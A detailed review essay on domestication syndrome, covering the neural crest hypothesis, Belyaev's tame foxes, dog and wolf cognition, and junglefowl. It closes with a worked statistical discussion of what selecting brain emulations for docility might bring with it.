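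- Domestic animals do not have significantly fewer neural crest cells than their wild relatives.
- Domestic animals have no mutations in neural crest genes.

Only the cell count would seriously test the hypothesis. Biologists already know from diseases and from experiments on chick embryos that losing neural crest cells damages the face and forebrain. And so many genes affect these cells that any domestic animal is likely to have mutations in some of them, whether or not the hypothesis is correct.

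In 2014, Wilkins and colleagues suggested transplanting labelled neural crest cells from chickens into junglefowl embryos to see whether the cells were less active than normal. Johnsson and colleagues reported in 2021 that no such studies had yet appeared. Even if chickens had fewer or slower neural crest cells, selection for tameness might not be the reason, because people have also bred chickens for meat and eggs. Embryos from the tame and unselected fox lines would be a better comparison.

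Researchers have also looked for indirect evidence in adult skulls. *Modularity patterns in mammalian domestication* (2021) compared skull bones that develop from neural crest cells with those that develop from the mesoderm, another embryonic tissue. If the hypothesis is right, skull shape should vary more in domestic mammals than in wild ones, especially in the neural crest bones. Gleeson and Wilson describe the evidence from such work as equivocal.

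### Similar pressures without a hidden link

Gleeson and Wilson argue that domestic animals resemble one another because captivity disrupts reproduction in similar ways. They describe four changes:

- Males compete less with one another, because keepers control their contests and remove aggressive animals.
- Females have fewer males to choose from, so traits that attract mates matter less.
- Food becomes more reliable and predators less of a threat, which favours females that breed more often and in more seasons.
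- Confinement and contact with people put mothers under stress, so females that cope well leave more young.

On this account, selection acts on each trait directly, and the traits need not share any genes. The account also predicts differences between species. For example, horns should shrink where males fight with them, and colours should change where males use them to signal. Domestication would often affect neural crest tissues because so many reproductive traits depend on those tissues, including antlers, large canine teeth and the pituitary gland.

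Gleeson and Wilson's main example is King and Donaldson's rats, which nobody deliberately selected for tameness. Captivity evidently selected for it anyway, so the experiment cannot distinguish Gleeson and Wilson's explanation from one based on tameness.

Reproductive disruption explains changes in fertility better than it explains white patches. Applying it to the foxes' coats would require evidence that white patches make it harder for wild foxes to win mates or raise young. Gleeson and Wilson accept that mutations affecting neural crest cells may cause some changes, such as piebald coats, so both accounts can be partly right.

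### Thyroid hormone and juvenile development

According to Lesch and Fitch (2024) in *The domestication of the larynx*, the zoologist Susan Crockford made an older proposal that domestication changed the timing of development and, with it, the level of thyroid hormone, which helps regulate growth. This might explain shorter snouts, since the hormone affects how the skull turns to bone, but Lesch and Fitch point out that it does not explain the full set of traits.

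Another idea is that domestic animals keep juvenile features as adults because their development slows or stops early. Raymond Coppinger co-wrote a version of this proposal in 1983. The evidence from the tame foxes is mixed. They develop fear later than ordinary foxes, but they start to hear and reach sexual maturity earlier. Early maturity could still preserve some juvenile features by ending growth sooner, but it wouldn't explain white patches, which fox cubs don't normally have.

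### What fox genomes show

In 2018, Anna Kukekova's team published the red fox's genome and compared DNA from ten tame, ten aggressive and ten unselected foxes. They looked for regions where the foxes in one line were unusually alike or where two lines were unusually different. Genetic drift can produce both patterns, so they used simulations to help distinguish it from selection. They identified 103 regions, and 30 of these overlapped with regions linked to behaviour in earlier crosses between tame and aggressive foxes, far more than expected by chance. Selection on behaviour therefore probably shaped at least some of the 103 regions.

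One region contains part of SorCS1, a gene whose protein helps deliver receptors to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. One version of this region made up 61% of the copies in the tame line, but the team did not find it in the aggressive line.

The researchers examined the grandchildren of crosses between the two lines to see whether the gene affected behaviour. In the four-minute behavioural test, a handler stands by the cage, opens the door, reaches towards the fox, then closes the door and stays nearby for a final minute. According to the University of Illinois, the tamest foxes keep clamouring for attention during that minute.

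Crossbred foxes with two copies of the tame line's version of SorCS1 sought more attention after contact than those with two copies of a version common in the aggressive line, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Variants on either side of the gene had no significant effect, which makes SorCS1 a good candidate. But this part of the chromosome explained less than 3% of the variation in that behaviour, and Kukekova cautioned that "tameness isn't associated with a single gene".

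The finding suggests that selection can make foxes tamer by changing how nerve cells communicate. This could happen without any change in neural crest cells, though they may also play a role, because many other genes contribute to tameness. The team did not test whether SorCS1 affects coats, ears or tails, so the result doesn't show whether the variants that make foxes tame have visible side effects.

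Finding a few neural crest genes among the 103 regions would be weak evidence for a neural crest mechanism. The regions contain 971 of the fox's 21,418 identified genes, or about 4.5%. If 100 genes affect the neural crest and are scattered at random, four or five should fall in these regions by chance, and the probability of finding none would be only about 1%. A list this long will also include other genes that seem relevant. For example, three lie at the edge of the stretch of DNA missing in Williams syndrome, a condition that often makes people unusually sociable.

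In *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* (2007), Lindberg, Björnerfeldt and colleagues compared gene activity in the brains of 9 tame and 17 unselected foxes from a Norwegian farm. The team's earlier work had found only small overall differences, but four genes related to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, were between 1.5 and 3.1 times less active in the tame foxes. Calmer foxes may have had less blood flowing through their brains, although Lindberg's team thinks this explains only part of the difference. None of the accounts predicted this result, and it cannot test the neural crest hypothesis directly because neural crest cells form and migrate in the embryo.

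### What should happen in a line bred only for tameness?

The best way to compare these accounts is to ask how a tame line should differ from an unselected line living in the same conditions:

| Account | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Neural crest shortage | Fewer or slower neural crest cells in tame embryos; some of the same gene variants affect tameness, coat and face | Direct cell comparison still needed; in crossbred rats, white spotting and tameness mapped to different places |
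| Reproductive disruption | Little difference beyond tameness and its direct effects, because both lines live in captivity | Fox skulls fit; white patches and curled tails fit poorly |
| Thyroid hormone | Different hormone levels during development | Hormone affects skull growth, but its link to tameness is conjectural |
| Retained juvenile development | Slower or shortened development, with more juvenile features in adults | Later fear fits; earlier hearing does not |

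The rat result comes closest to testing the neural crest hypothesis's central claim, that tameness and physical traits share genes. It counts against a strong link, but not against the many small shared effects that Wilkins and colleagues expect. In the junglefowl cross, genomic regions affecting fear and brain size were close together, but the data could not show whether the same genes were responsible.

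Reproductive disruption makes a clear prediction about the foxes only because both farm lines are kept in the same captive conditions. The skulls fit that prediction well, but the tame line's extra white patches and curled tails need another explanation.

Lesch and Fitch propose studying the larynx, which would be easier to study than embryos. Its thyroid cartilage develops almost entirely from neural crest cells and has a separate origin from the thyroid gland. They argue that only the neural crest hypothesis predicts that this cartilage will differ in domestic animals. This claim is too strong for domestication in general, because Gleeson and Wilson count male voices among the traits that mating competition shapes. It is more reasonable when comparing tame and unselected foxes, which experience similar disruption to their mating.

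Tame foxes greet people with bursts of explosive calls, but this could be a change in behaviour rather than anatomy. Lesch and Fitch know of no study of the foxes' larynxes. They also do not predict whether the laryngeal cartilage should be larger or smaller, because an excess of neural crest cells can stunt the larynx too. Since there is only one tame line of foxes, a change in their larynxes would be much more convincing if it also appeared in tame rats.

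## Does breeding for tameness change how animals think?

Dogs are unusually good at following a pointing finger, and may be better at it than chimpanzees or wolves. Early dog keepers may have favoured animals that understood people, or they may have favoured calm animals, which understood people better as a side effect. Studying dogs alone can't show which happened, because people have wanted both qualities in them for thousands of years. Belyaev's foxes are a better test, because the institute bred them for tameness and never for following gestures.

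### Fox cubs and pointing

Brian Hare, a biological anthropologist, worked with Trut and others to test the foxes and published the results in 2005. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes four experiments. In the first, Hare's team compared 11 tame fox cubs with 11 dog puppies, all between two and four months old. The animals first had three or four play sessions to get used to the room and the experimenter, who waited for them to make contact.

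In the test, one experimenter pretended to put food in each of two bowls but left it in only one, while a second held the animal the same distance from both. The first experimenter got the animal's attention, then looked and pointed at the correct bowl until the animal chose. Each animal had 18 trials. If it went to the wrong bowl first, the experimenter showed it the food but did not let it eat.

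The cubs and puppies both found the food well above chance, and did about equally well. When the experimenter looked at the cub without pointing, the ten cubs tested could not reliably find the food, so they were not finding it by smell. The cubs did not improve over the 18 trials, which suggests they did not learn what the gesture meant during the test. But the study was too small to show that cubs and puppies are equally skilled. With 11 animals in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 1.25 standard deviations.

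In another experiment, tame and unselected cubs took the same pointing test. Both groups followed the gesture more often than expected by chance, but the tame cubs did so significantly more often than the unselected cubs.

The other two experiments used toys. Hare's team showed 17 tame and 17 unselected cubs a pair of flexible metal toys that made a small noise when moved. The experimenter looked at one toy, pointed at it and touched it, then pushed both within the cub's reach. Every cub played with one. The tame cubs chose the touched toy more often than chance would predict, while the unselected cubs did not. When the team repeated the test using an object instead of a hand to move the toy, the two groups did not differ significantly.

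### New ability or less fear?

Selection for tameness could have given the foxes a new social ability, or it could have removed a fear that stopped them from using one all foxes have. Hare's team favoured the second explanation. In Air & Space Magazine, Hare described the change in dogs as "far more simple" than a gain in major cognitive abilities, and said it "starts with emotional restraint".

The results mostly support this. Unselected cubs also followed the pointing hand above chance, so they already had the basic ability. In the toy tests, they were more likely to choose a toy moved by an object than one touched by a person. They could evidently notice which toy had moved, but a human hand seems to have deterred them.

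The experiments can rule out some differences in motivation but not all. The unselected cubs were as likely as the tame ones to approach a new person or object, and all of them played with a toy, so they were not refusing to take part. But they approached much more slowly. In the pointing test, a cub that is nervous about the person may miss the gesture because it is watching the person's face or looking for a way out. To separate fear from understanding, researchers could test whether the calmest unselected cubs follow pointing as well as tame cubs do. If they don't, reduced fear is probably not the whole explanation.

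The claim that nobody selected the foxes for social skill also needs qualifying. In the breeders' test, a person offered food by hand, and the breeders favoured cubs that came to the person, so a cub that paid close attention to hands would probably have scored well. The breeders may therefore have selected for watching hands, which is a large part of following a pointing finger, even though they did not select for following the finger itself. Tame cubs may also have learned more from these meetings, because they become fearful later than other cubs.

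Evidence from wolves is mixed. *The early ontogeny of human-dog communication* reports that dogs follow gestures such as pointing better than wolves, even when people hand-raise both in the same environment. But *The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans* (Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which wolves raised like dogs followed a person's gaze into the distance and around barriers at least as well as dogs did. *Social learning from humans or conspecifics* found that wolves and dogs learned equally well from a person who hid a chick for them to find. Both could tell when the person had only pretended to hide it.

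Wolves can therefore use a good deal of human social information without any selection for tameness, if people raise them from an early age. Selection may mainly reduce how much contact an animal needs with people before it pays attention to them. *Cooperative but Dependent*, a study of dog breeds, cites evidence that dog puppies follow human visual signals at a younger age than tame wolves do.

### Bigger brains in both tame and aggressive foxes

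Many domestic animals have relatively small brains, so tame foxes might be expected to have them too. In *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness and aggression*, Hecht, Kukekova and colleagues (2021) used MRI to measure grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, in 30 male foxes from the tame, aggressive and unselected lines.

Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than the unselected foxes. The enlarged regions in the two groups overlapped substantially. They included the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the amygdala (which is involved in fear) and parts of the prefrontal cortex (which helps control behaviour).

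Hecht's team found that breeding foxes for tameness and breeding them for aggression had much the same effect, enlarging the amygdala and prefrontal cortex relative to unselected foxes. If the team had scanned only tame and unselected foxes, they would naturally have attributed the enlargement to selection for tameness, which would have been a mistake, or at least incomplete. They would have missed most of the change if they had compared only tame and aggressive foxes, because it occurred in both.

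Harvard Gazette's *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution* (2021) reports that the researchers' leading explanation is that rapid selection on behaviour may increase grey matter at first, whichever behaviour breeders choose. This is possible, but two lines are too few to establish a general rule. Both selected lines also respond to people more strongly than unselected foxes do, so the extra grey matter might be linked to a strong response, friendly or hostile. Inbreeding or different handling could also have affected both selected lines, or the unselected line may have changed.

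Hecht's team also looked for networks, sets of regions whose sizes vary together from fox to fox. In one network, which links the prefrontal cortex with the hypothalamus, both the tame and aggressive lines differed from the unselected foxes. The hypothalamus starts the stress response, so if the study had not included the aggressive line, this difference would have looked like an obvious cause of the tame foxes' low cortisol.

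In a second network, which links the prefrontal cortex with the cerebellum, the unselected foxes fell between the tame and aggressive ones. We would expect this pattern if the network affected tameness, but it could also easily arise by chance. If three lines drift apart at random, the unselected line will fall in the middle one time in three.

The larger brains are also hard to reconcile with Kistner's skull measurements, which showed no significant difference in braincase size between tame and unselected foxes. The studies used different animals and methods, and both samples were small.

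Tame foxes also produce more new neurons as adults in the hippocampus, according to *Selection for tameness, a key behavioral trait of domestication* (2015). Most neurons form before or soon after birth, but in many mammals the hippocampus keeps adding some. The hippocampus helps with memory and restrains the stress response, so more new neurons might help a fox learn that people are harmless. But lower stress could instead be the cause of the extra neurons, because stress hormones suppress the growth of new neurons in laboratory rodents, and tame foxes have less cortisol. Raising unselected foxes in calmer conditions would show whether low stress is enough to produce the extra neurons. Hecht's result also makes it worth checking whether aggressive foxes have more new neurons too.

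### Do dogs leave problems to people?

Deference is the mental side effect closest to obedience. A deferential animal tends to leave a problem to someone else or to trust a person over its own evidence. Most research on this compares dogs with wolves.

In the standard test, called an unsolvable task, an animal learns to get food by tipping over a container, and then the experimenter fastens the container down. Marshall-Pescini's team describes an influential study by Miklósi and colleagues, in which four-month-old pet dogs looked at their owner sooner and for longer than wolves of the same age raised like pets. Researchers often took this look as a request for help.

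Marshall-Pescini's team tested whether dogs look at people because they want help or because they give up sooner. They compared adult wolves with dogs raised and kept in packs in the same way at Austria's Wolf Science Center. They also tested pet dogs in Vienna and dogs living on the streets in India. Each animal had three solvable trials, followed by a three-minute unsolvable one:

| Group | Animals | Average time to get food when solvable | Looked at a person when unsolvable |
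|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 15 | 4.0 seconds | 11 |
| Pack dogs, raised like the wolves | 14 | 12.2 seconds | 14 |
| Pet dogs | 19 | 6.4 seconds | 19 |
| Free-ranging dogs | 11 | 20.8 seconds | 11 |

The wolves spent longer working on the fastened container than any group of dogs. Four wolves never looked at a person, and three of them spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds on the container. Among the animals that did look, wolves looked less often and for less time than dogs. But these differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for how long each animal spent on the container. Regardless of group, animals that gave up sooner looked at people sooner and for longer.

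This suggests that dogs and wolves differ more in persistence than in their interest in people. But the adjustment doesn't settle this, because an animal can't easily work on a container and watch a person at the same time. The longer it persists, the less time it has to look, so the two measures would be related even if dogs gave up early to ask for help.

The difference in whether animals looked at all is also uncertain for the wolves and dogs raised the same way. All four animals that never looked were wolves, but if four of these 29 animals were picked at random, all four would be wolves about 6% of the time. The wolves also had a larger, steel container, and Marshall-Pescini's team notes that animals as strong as wolves may take longer to decide that a container won't move.

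### What happens when nobody is there?

Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*, tested 12 wolves and 17 dogs with the same upbringing, also at the Wolf Science Center but with no person present. The animals had not eaten the evening before. In its home enclosure, each found a perforated ball or pipe chained to the ground, with sausage and meat inside that it could not reach. The researchers watched by remote camera and ended the test once the animal had ignored the object for five minutes.

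The wolves still persisted longer than the dogs, so the dogs were not giving up just because someone was nearby to help. These dogs and wolves had similar experience of people, so the difference is unlikely to come from dogs having learned that people solve problems. Animals that persisted with one object also tended to persist with the other, which suggests that persistence is a fairly stable trait.

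Rao's team thinks wolves are more persistent than dogs because of how the two species feed. Between 51% and 90% of wolf hunts fail, so a wolf that gives up easily may starve. Most of the world's dogs scavenge, and a scavenger that can't open one thing can often find something else. If this explanation is right, dogs became less persistent because they lived on human waste, not because people bred them to be tame.

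Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?*, tested the help-seeking explanation more directly. They used three containers that a dog could move and one that it could not. They tested 20 pet dogs alone, with an experimenter, with a cardboard figure of a person and with a plain cardboard object. They also tested 31 free-ranging dogs in Morocco, though not in every condition. The experimenter never handled the food in front of the dogs. In earlier studies, a dog might have looked at the person simply because that person had refilled the container.

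Lazzaroni's team concluded that dogs stop trying and then look at whatever is most noticeable, usually the human, rather than looking at people to ask for help. If they were asking for help, pet dogs should give up sooner when a person is present and look at that person more readily than at cardboard.

Dogs may still ask for help. Hirschi, Mazzini and Riemer (2022), in *Disentangling help-seeking and giving up*, cite studies in which dogs requested rewards from people and adjusted their signals to whether the person was paying attention. But much of the research on dogs' dependence relies on dogs glancing at a person after a failed attempt, which is weak evidence of deference.

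### Ancestry, upbringing and training

Both inheritance and experience affect how often dogs look at people during these tasks. Marshall-Pescini's team reviews evidence that experience matters. Labradors raised in kennels with little human contact looked at people later and for less time than pet Labradors. In two larger studies, of 175 and 125 pet dogs, older dogs looked at people for longer than younger ones, perhaps because people had helped them more often.

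Training has mixed effects, and teaching a dog to cooperate evidently doesn't always make it more dependent. Marshall-Pescini's team reports that dogs trained for agility, which requires constant coordination with the owner, looked at people more than untrained pets or search-and-rescue dogs did. Rao's team cites another study in which agility, retriever and search-and-rescue dogs solved problems more independently than untrained pets, which looked at their owners for longer.

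The free-ranging dogs in India looked at people about as much as the pets did, although people had presumably given them far less help. This seems to favour ancestry over experience, but the 11 free-ranging dogs in the final sample may have been unusually friendly and used to being fed. The researchers could only test dogs that were comfortable with them. Of the 46 they approached, 16 would not eat the food or were too wary to come near, and they excluded others for failing the solvable task or because of interruptions.

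Differences between breeds provide some evidence for inheritance. In *Wolf-like or dog-like?*, 14 of 17 dogs from a breed with recent wolf ancestry never looked at people during the solvable trials, unlike German shepherds and Labradors. In the unsolvable trial, all three breeds explored the apparatus about equally, but the wolf-like dogs used different tactics and spent more time on physical attempts. *Cooperative but Dependent* found that how much a dog looked at people in a difficult task was influenced by the work it was bred for and whether that work involved cooperating with people.

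If cooperative breeds defer more than other tame dogs, at least some of their deference comes from being bred to work with people. Tame foxes were not bred for this, so giving tame and unselected foxes a box they can't open, with nobody present, would show whether selection for tameness alone makes an animal give up sooner.

### Following a person who is wrong

Deference is clearer when an animal follows a person against its own evidence. In *Do Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) Make Counterproductive Choices*, Marshall-Pescini, Passalacqua and colleagues (2012) studied why dogs that normally choose the larger of two amounts of food can lose this preference when a person favours the smaller one. They separated the social and communicative parts of the person's behaviour and found that the errors came from a social bias, and that the person handling the food was enough to have a powerful effect.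 A dog may therefore go to the smaller portion because a person drew its attention there, without believing that the person knows better.

*Is dogs' tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues* describes an earlier experiment in which dogs watched someone move food from one bucket to another. A person then suggested the empty bucket, and 38.5% of the dogs chose it, so most trusted what they had seen. More dogs followed the suggestion when the person was mistaken about where the food was, so they seem to have distinguished between a mistaken person and one who knew the bucket was empty.

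These errors may not come from domestication. The same article compares the false-belief result with later findings that human infants and chimpanzees also shifted their responses towards another individual's mistaken view. Nobody has bred chimpanzees for tameness, so the tendency to be influenced by others' beliefs may be much older than dogs.

Researchers also disagree about what a pointing gesture means to a dog. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* reviews evidence that dogs may treat it as an order to go somewhere rather than as information about food. If so, a dog that goes to an empty bucket is obeying, and may know the bucket holds no food. But in one study the review describes, dogs ignored a person's gesture when they had better information. They followed children's pointing as often as adults' and ignored dishonest pointing from both, which suggests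 that they cared more about reliability than authority.

In these experiments, a minority of dogs put a person's suggestion ahead of their own evidence. Selection for tameness may not be the cause, because pet dogs also have long experience of people who feed and train them. Repeating the bucket experiment with wolves and dogs raised alike would test the effect of ancestry, and repeating it with foxes bred for tameness and unselected foxes would test the effect of that selection.

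### Learning and fear in junglefowl

The Swedish junglefowl offer a rare test of learning in lines bred for more or less fear of people. Katajamaa and Jensen (2020), in *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, tested chicks from the ninth and tenth generations. In one test of habituation, which is learning to stop reacting to something harmless, they put eight-day-old chicks in a small arena, flashed a blue light, and scored each reaction from no response to frantic wing-flapping or freezing.

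Twenty chicks from each line saw five flashes of light on the first day and ten on the second. A separate group of 10 high-fear and 9 low-fear chicks saw only the ten flashes on the second day. Katajamaa and Jensen report that the lines behaved similarly the first time they saw the light. On the second day, among chicks that had already seen the flashes, the low-fear ones reacted less than the high-fear ones, which behaved much like chicks seeing the light for the first time. This suggests that the low-fear chicks remembered better that the flash was harmless.

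The paper's statistics do not match this description. The lines differed significantly among inexperienced chicks (z = −2.61) but not among experienced ones (z = 0.45). The two results may have been swapped. Even so, the lines did not differ significantly in either group in how fast reactions declined over the ten flashes. The direct test of memory would be whether a day's experience helped low-fear chicks more than high-fear chicks, but the paper does not report this. The claim that selection changed fear memory is therefore plausible but poorly supported.

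The second test measured ordinary learning about rewards. Katajamaa and Jensen gave 15 high-fear and 16 low-fear chicks mealworms in a compartment with either striped or dotted walls, and nothing in the other compartment. A day later, the chicks could choose between the two. The two lines did not differ in their first choice or in how long they spent on the side where they had found food.

The lines may still differ in how well they learn. The chicks had only five 30-second sessions in each compartment, while the recommended training time for chickens is 25 to 30 minutes. If few chicks had learned where the food was, the test could not have detected a difference between the lines. The test also used so few chicks that it could have missed anything less than a large effect.

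The brain findings add little to this. *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size* found that selection also affected the number and density of neurons in the cerebellum, and *Proportional Cerebellum Size Predicts Fear Habituation in Chickens* links the cerebellum's relative size to habituation. But Katajamaa and Jensen say they have no evidence that brain size explains the behaviour of their lines. They also acknowledge that genetic drift could have caused the differences, since they had only one line of each kind.

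### Are domestic animals less intelligent?

Studies comparing domestic and wild animals don't consistently find that domestic animals are less intelligent, though people often assume they are because they no longer need to find food or avoid predators. Bessa Ferreira, Lansade and colleagues reviewed 88 such studies in *Are domesticated animals dumber than their wild relatives?* (2023). Wild animals did better in about 30% of the studies, domestic animals did better in another 30%, and the two performed similarly in the remaining 40%.

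The reviewers consider the question unresolved. Counting studies doesn't show how large the differences were, and an even split could result from real effects in opposite directions. For example, domestic animals might do better when a task involves people and worse when it requires persistence. In many of these comparisons, the wild and domestic animals were also raised differently. Still, if domestication generally made animals much less intelligent, we would expect wild animals to do better in far more of the studies.

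Other work also suggests caution about dogs' supposed social genius. A University of Exeter review of more than 300 papers found several cases where researchers had overstated dogs' abilities. For each task where dogs seemed exceptional, the reviewers found another suitable species that did at least as well. *Domestication and breeding objective did not shape the interpretation* found no difference between wild and domestic goats in how they used physical or social cues to find a reward. Domestication therefore doesn't always make animals better at reading people, though farmers bred goats mainly for production rather than companionship.

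An apparent difference in ability may sometimes be a difference in interest. *Evidence of object permanence, short-term spatial memory, causality, understanding of object properties* tested five species of hoofed mammals. The species differed in only one task, which was to work out where an object was hidden from the size and slope of the covers. Goats and llamas did better at this than guanacos, zebras and rhinos. Llamas descend from guanacos, so domestication could have contributed. But the study suggests that domestic animals may simply be more interested in human-made objects, which gives them more chances to learn how those objects work.

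## What would selecting human minds for docility bring with it?

Breeders have to wait for each generation of foxes or junglefowl to grow up, but selection could be much faster if people could copy minds. An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain, made by scanning the brain in fine detail and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Technicians could run as many copies as they had hardware for, so a few people's minds could supply most of the world's workers. Buyers choosing whose minds to use might prefer docile people.

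### Which minds would buyers copy?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies standard economics to a world run by emulations. He expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, but does not predict that buyers will look for docility. In the *Introduction*, he expects emulations to be more agreeable, conscientious and law-abiding than people today, and less neurotic (less prone to anxiety, anger and depression). He also expects them to be "more defiant of rules and authority when young". He thinks they will flatter their bosses more, but only because they will behave like people who gain power today, who also ask more directly for what they want.

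Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* collects passages in which Hanson expects emulations to accept authority and hierarchy more readily than people in rich countries do. Hanson reasons that emulations would be poor and that poorer societies tend to hold such values, so this, too, is not an effect of selecting for docility.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, expects much stronger selection for docility. In a review for Econlib (2016), he asked why emulations would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, who would serve their employers without complaint.

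In *The Future of Slavery* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replied that docility gets little emphasis in research on hiring and on historical slavery. His evidence is thin, since he found no data on docility among enslaved people. He reports that buyers in the American South valued a guarantee that a person would not run away, which suggests that some of them cared about docility. Caplan (2016) responded by comparing emulations to farm animals "bred for docility", and predicted that most would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". His prediction about personality does not follow even if buyers want docility, because the most docile person alive still has tastes, memories and a sense of humour, and a copy would keep them.

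Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes selection for willingness to die for the group. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members let others delete them when that serves the group's aims. Their owners could check their loyalty with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Shulman does not discuss docility, and these emulations need not be docile. Some might accept deletion because they think they survive as long as a near-identical copy does. Others might care more about a cause than about their own lives, as some soldiers do, and such zealots could be very hard to command.

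In one alarming case Shulman describes, a first strike would destroy an enemy, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own population. Emulations used to deletion might see those losses as routine, where ordinary people would see a disaster. This attitude would follow directly from the selected trait, so no separate genetic or statistical link is needed to explain it.

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing minds further in that direction "would cost us somewhere else". He gives no evidence of how large that loss would be. Evolution also balanced loyalty against needs such as surviving and raising children, some of which might matter less to an emulation.

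The side effects depend partly on how selective buyers of digital minds have to be. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his suggestion that people might select digital minds for liking a slave-like life. One commenter replied that buyers wouldn't need to be very selective if many people would agree to have copies of themselves work for low wages. If buyers only had to exclude the less docile half of the population, the people they chose would average 0.8 standard deviations (SD) above the mean for docility, and any side effects would be small.

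### Copying a person is not breeding

Caplan's comparison with farm animals is misleading because buyers would copy existing people rather than breed from them. A copied mind keeps the effects of the original person's upbringing and experience as well as their genes, so a buyer needs to know the phenotypic correlation between two traits rather than the genetic correlation a breeder uses. For example, if strict schooling made people both docile and tidy, copies of docile people would be tidy from the start.

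Copying also produces the whole change in one step. A buyer could copy the most docile person available, but copying alone could not produce a more docile mind. Breeders can produce animals tamer than any of the founders, because each generation combines gene variants from different parents.

Shulman also describes how buyers could go further. They could train thousands or millions of copies of one person in different ways, keep the copies with the best results, delete the rest and repeat. Correlations between traits across people would then be a poor guide to side effects, because even if docile people tend to be gullible, training one person to be more docile would not necessarily make that person more gullible.

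### A worked example

Suppose a buyer can choose among a million people, and that docility and gullibility both follow a bell curve, with a correlation (r) of 0.3 between them. The correlation is invented for illustration. The most docile person will probably be about 4.9 SD above the average for docility. On average, such a person's gullibility would be:

r × docility = 0.3 × 4.9 ≈ 1.5 SD above the mean

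Individuals vary widely around this figure, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or about 0.95. The most docile person could easily be anywhere from 0.4 SD below the mean in gullibility to 3.3 SD above it, and has about a 6% chance of being less gullible than average.

Every copy would also share that person's other peculiarities, which resembles a founder event in breeding. On a trait unrelated to docility, one person is typically about 0.8 SD above or below the mean. If the buyer copied the thousand most docile people equally, these differences would mostly cancel out. But the group would still be about 1.0 SD more gullible than average, because that shift comes from selecting for docility.

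A buyer who can measure gullibility has a better option, which is to shortlist the thousand most docile people and copy the least gullible of them. The table shows what to expect for different correlations, in standard deviations from the mean:

| Correlation with docility | Gullibility of the most docile person | Chance that this person is less gullible than average | Gullibility of the least gullible person on the shortlist |
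|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.5 | 31% | −2.9 |
| 0.2 | +1.0 | 16% | −2.5 |
| 0.3 | +1.5 | 6% | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | +2.4 | 0.3% | −1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the buyer can usually find someone about 2 SD less gullible than average who is still more docile than 99.9% of people. The gullibility test doesn't have to be very accurate. Even if half the variation in its scores were error, the lowest scorer on the shortlist would still be about 1.1 SD less gullible than the mean, on average.

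Avoiding several side effects at once is harder. About 146 of the thousand candidates would be less gullible than average. If two more unwanted traits each had the same correlation with docility and were otherwise unrelated, only about three candidates would be below average on all three traits. With a fourth such trait, probably none would be below average on all four.

The buyer cannot use this method for a trait that nobody has measured. Suppose one such trait is a tendency to hide mistakes, and that it also has a correlation of 0.3 with docility. The chosen person would probably be about 1 SD above average on this trait, and so would every copy. Shulman's staged situations could reveal such a habit before the buyer made a million copies, but only if someone thought to test for it.

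The example also assumes the buyer can choose from ordinary people. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the candidates would be people willing to undergo that. They might be unusual in other ways before anyone selected them for docility. A correlation measured in ordinary people also may not hold for the most docile person in a million, whose docility could have an unusual cause.

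### Williams syndrome

*WBSCR Locus* (Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that can make people unusually friendly. It affects between one in 7,000 and one in 20,000 newborns, and about 95% of people with it are missing one copy of the same 24 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7. People with the syndrome also tend to have intellectual disability, anxiety, sensitive hearing and distinctive faces. People with an extra copy of the region often have autism and delayed speech, so the number of copies matters for social behaviour.

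This does not mean that friendliness itself causes the other symptoms. Many people with the syndrome have narrowed arteries because one of the missing genes makes elastin, the protein that keeps blood vessels stretchy. GTF2I, a leading candidate for the social effects, is a different gene in the same stretch of DNA. The deletion removes a copy of each, but friendly people without the syndrome still have two copies of the elastin gene.

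A condition this rare also has almost no effect on correlations in the general population. If it affected one person in 10,000 and raised both friendliness and another trait by 2 SD, it would add only 0.0004 (0.0001 × 2 × 2) to the correlation between the two traits. The syndrome shows that a genetic change can greatly increase sociability, but not which traits usually accompany sociability in people without it.

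A buyer who selected strongly for friendliness could still end up with people who have the syndrome. On the same assumptions, about 100 people in a million would have it, and about 14 of them would be among the thousand friendliest. A thousand people chosen at random would have only about a one in ten chance of including anyone with it. Selecting from the extremes can therefore bring in rare conditions that barely affect ordinary correlations. A genetic test would identify these people, but it would not catch every unusual cause of friendliness.

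Dogs offer some evidence that milder changes in the same region affect sociability. Researchers found 89 structural variants there, each an insertion of mobile DNA, and linked four to how much attention dogs pay to social stimuli. One variant is in GTF2I and another in the related gene GTF2IRD1. The other two are in a gene that people with Williams syndrome usually still have both copies of. Shepelev and colleagues suggest that a large deletion could change the activity of neighbouring genes like this one by altering how the DNA folds. This is possible, but it makes the parallel between dogs and people less direct than it first appears.

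Friendliness also differs from docility and from low fear. People with Williams syndrome are often anxious, and their eagerness for company is more like active tameness (the motivation to approach people) than a willingness to follow instructions.

### Did humans domesticate themselves?

According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans evolved to be less aggressive, as domestic animals did, but through selection by other humans. Supporters point to changes such as flatter faces and greater social tolerance. They also cite bonobos, which are less aggressive than chimpanzees and have brains about 8% smaller.

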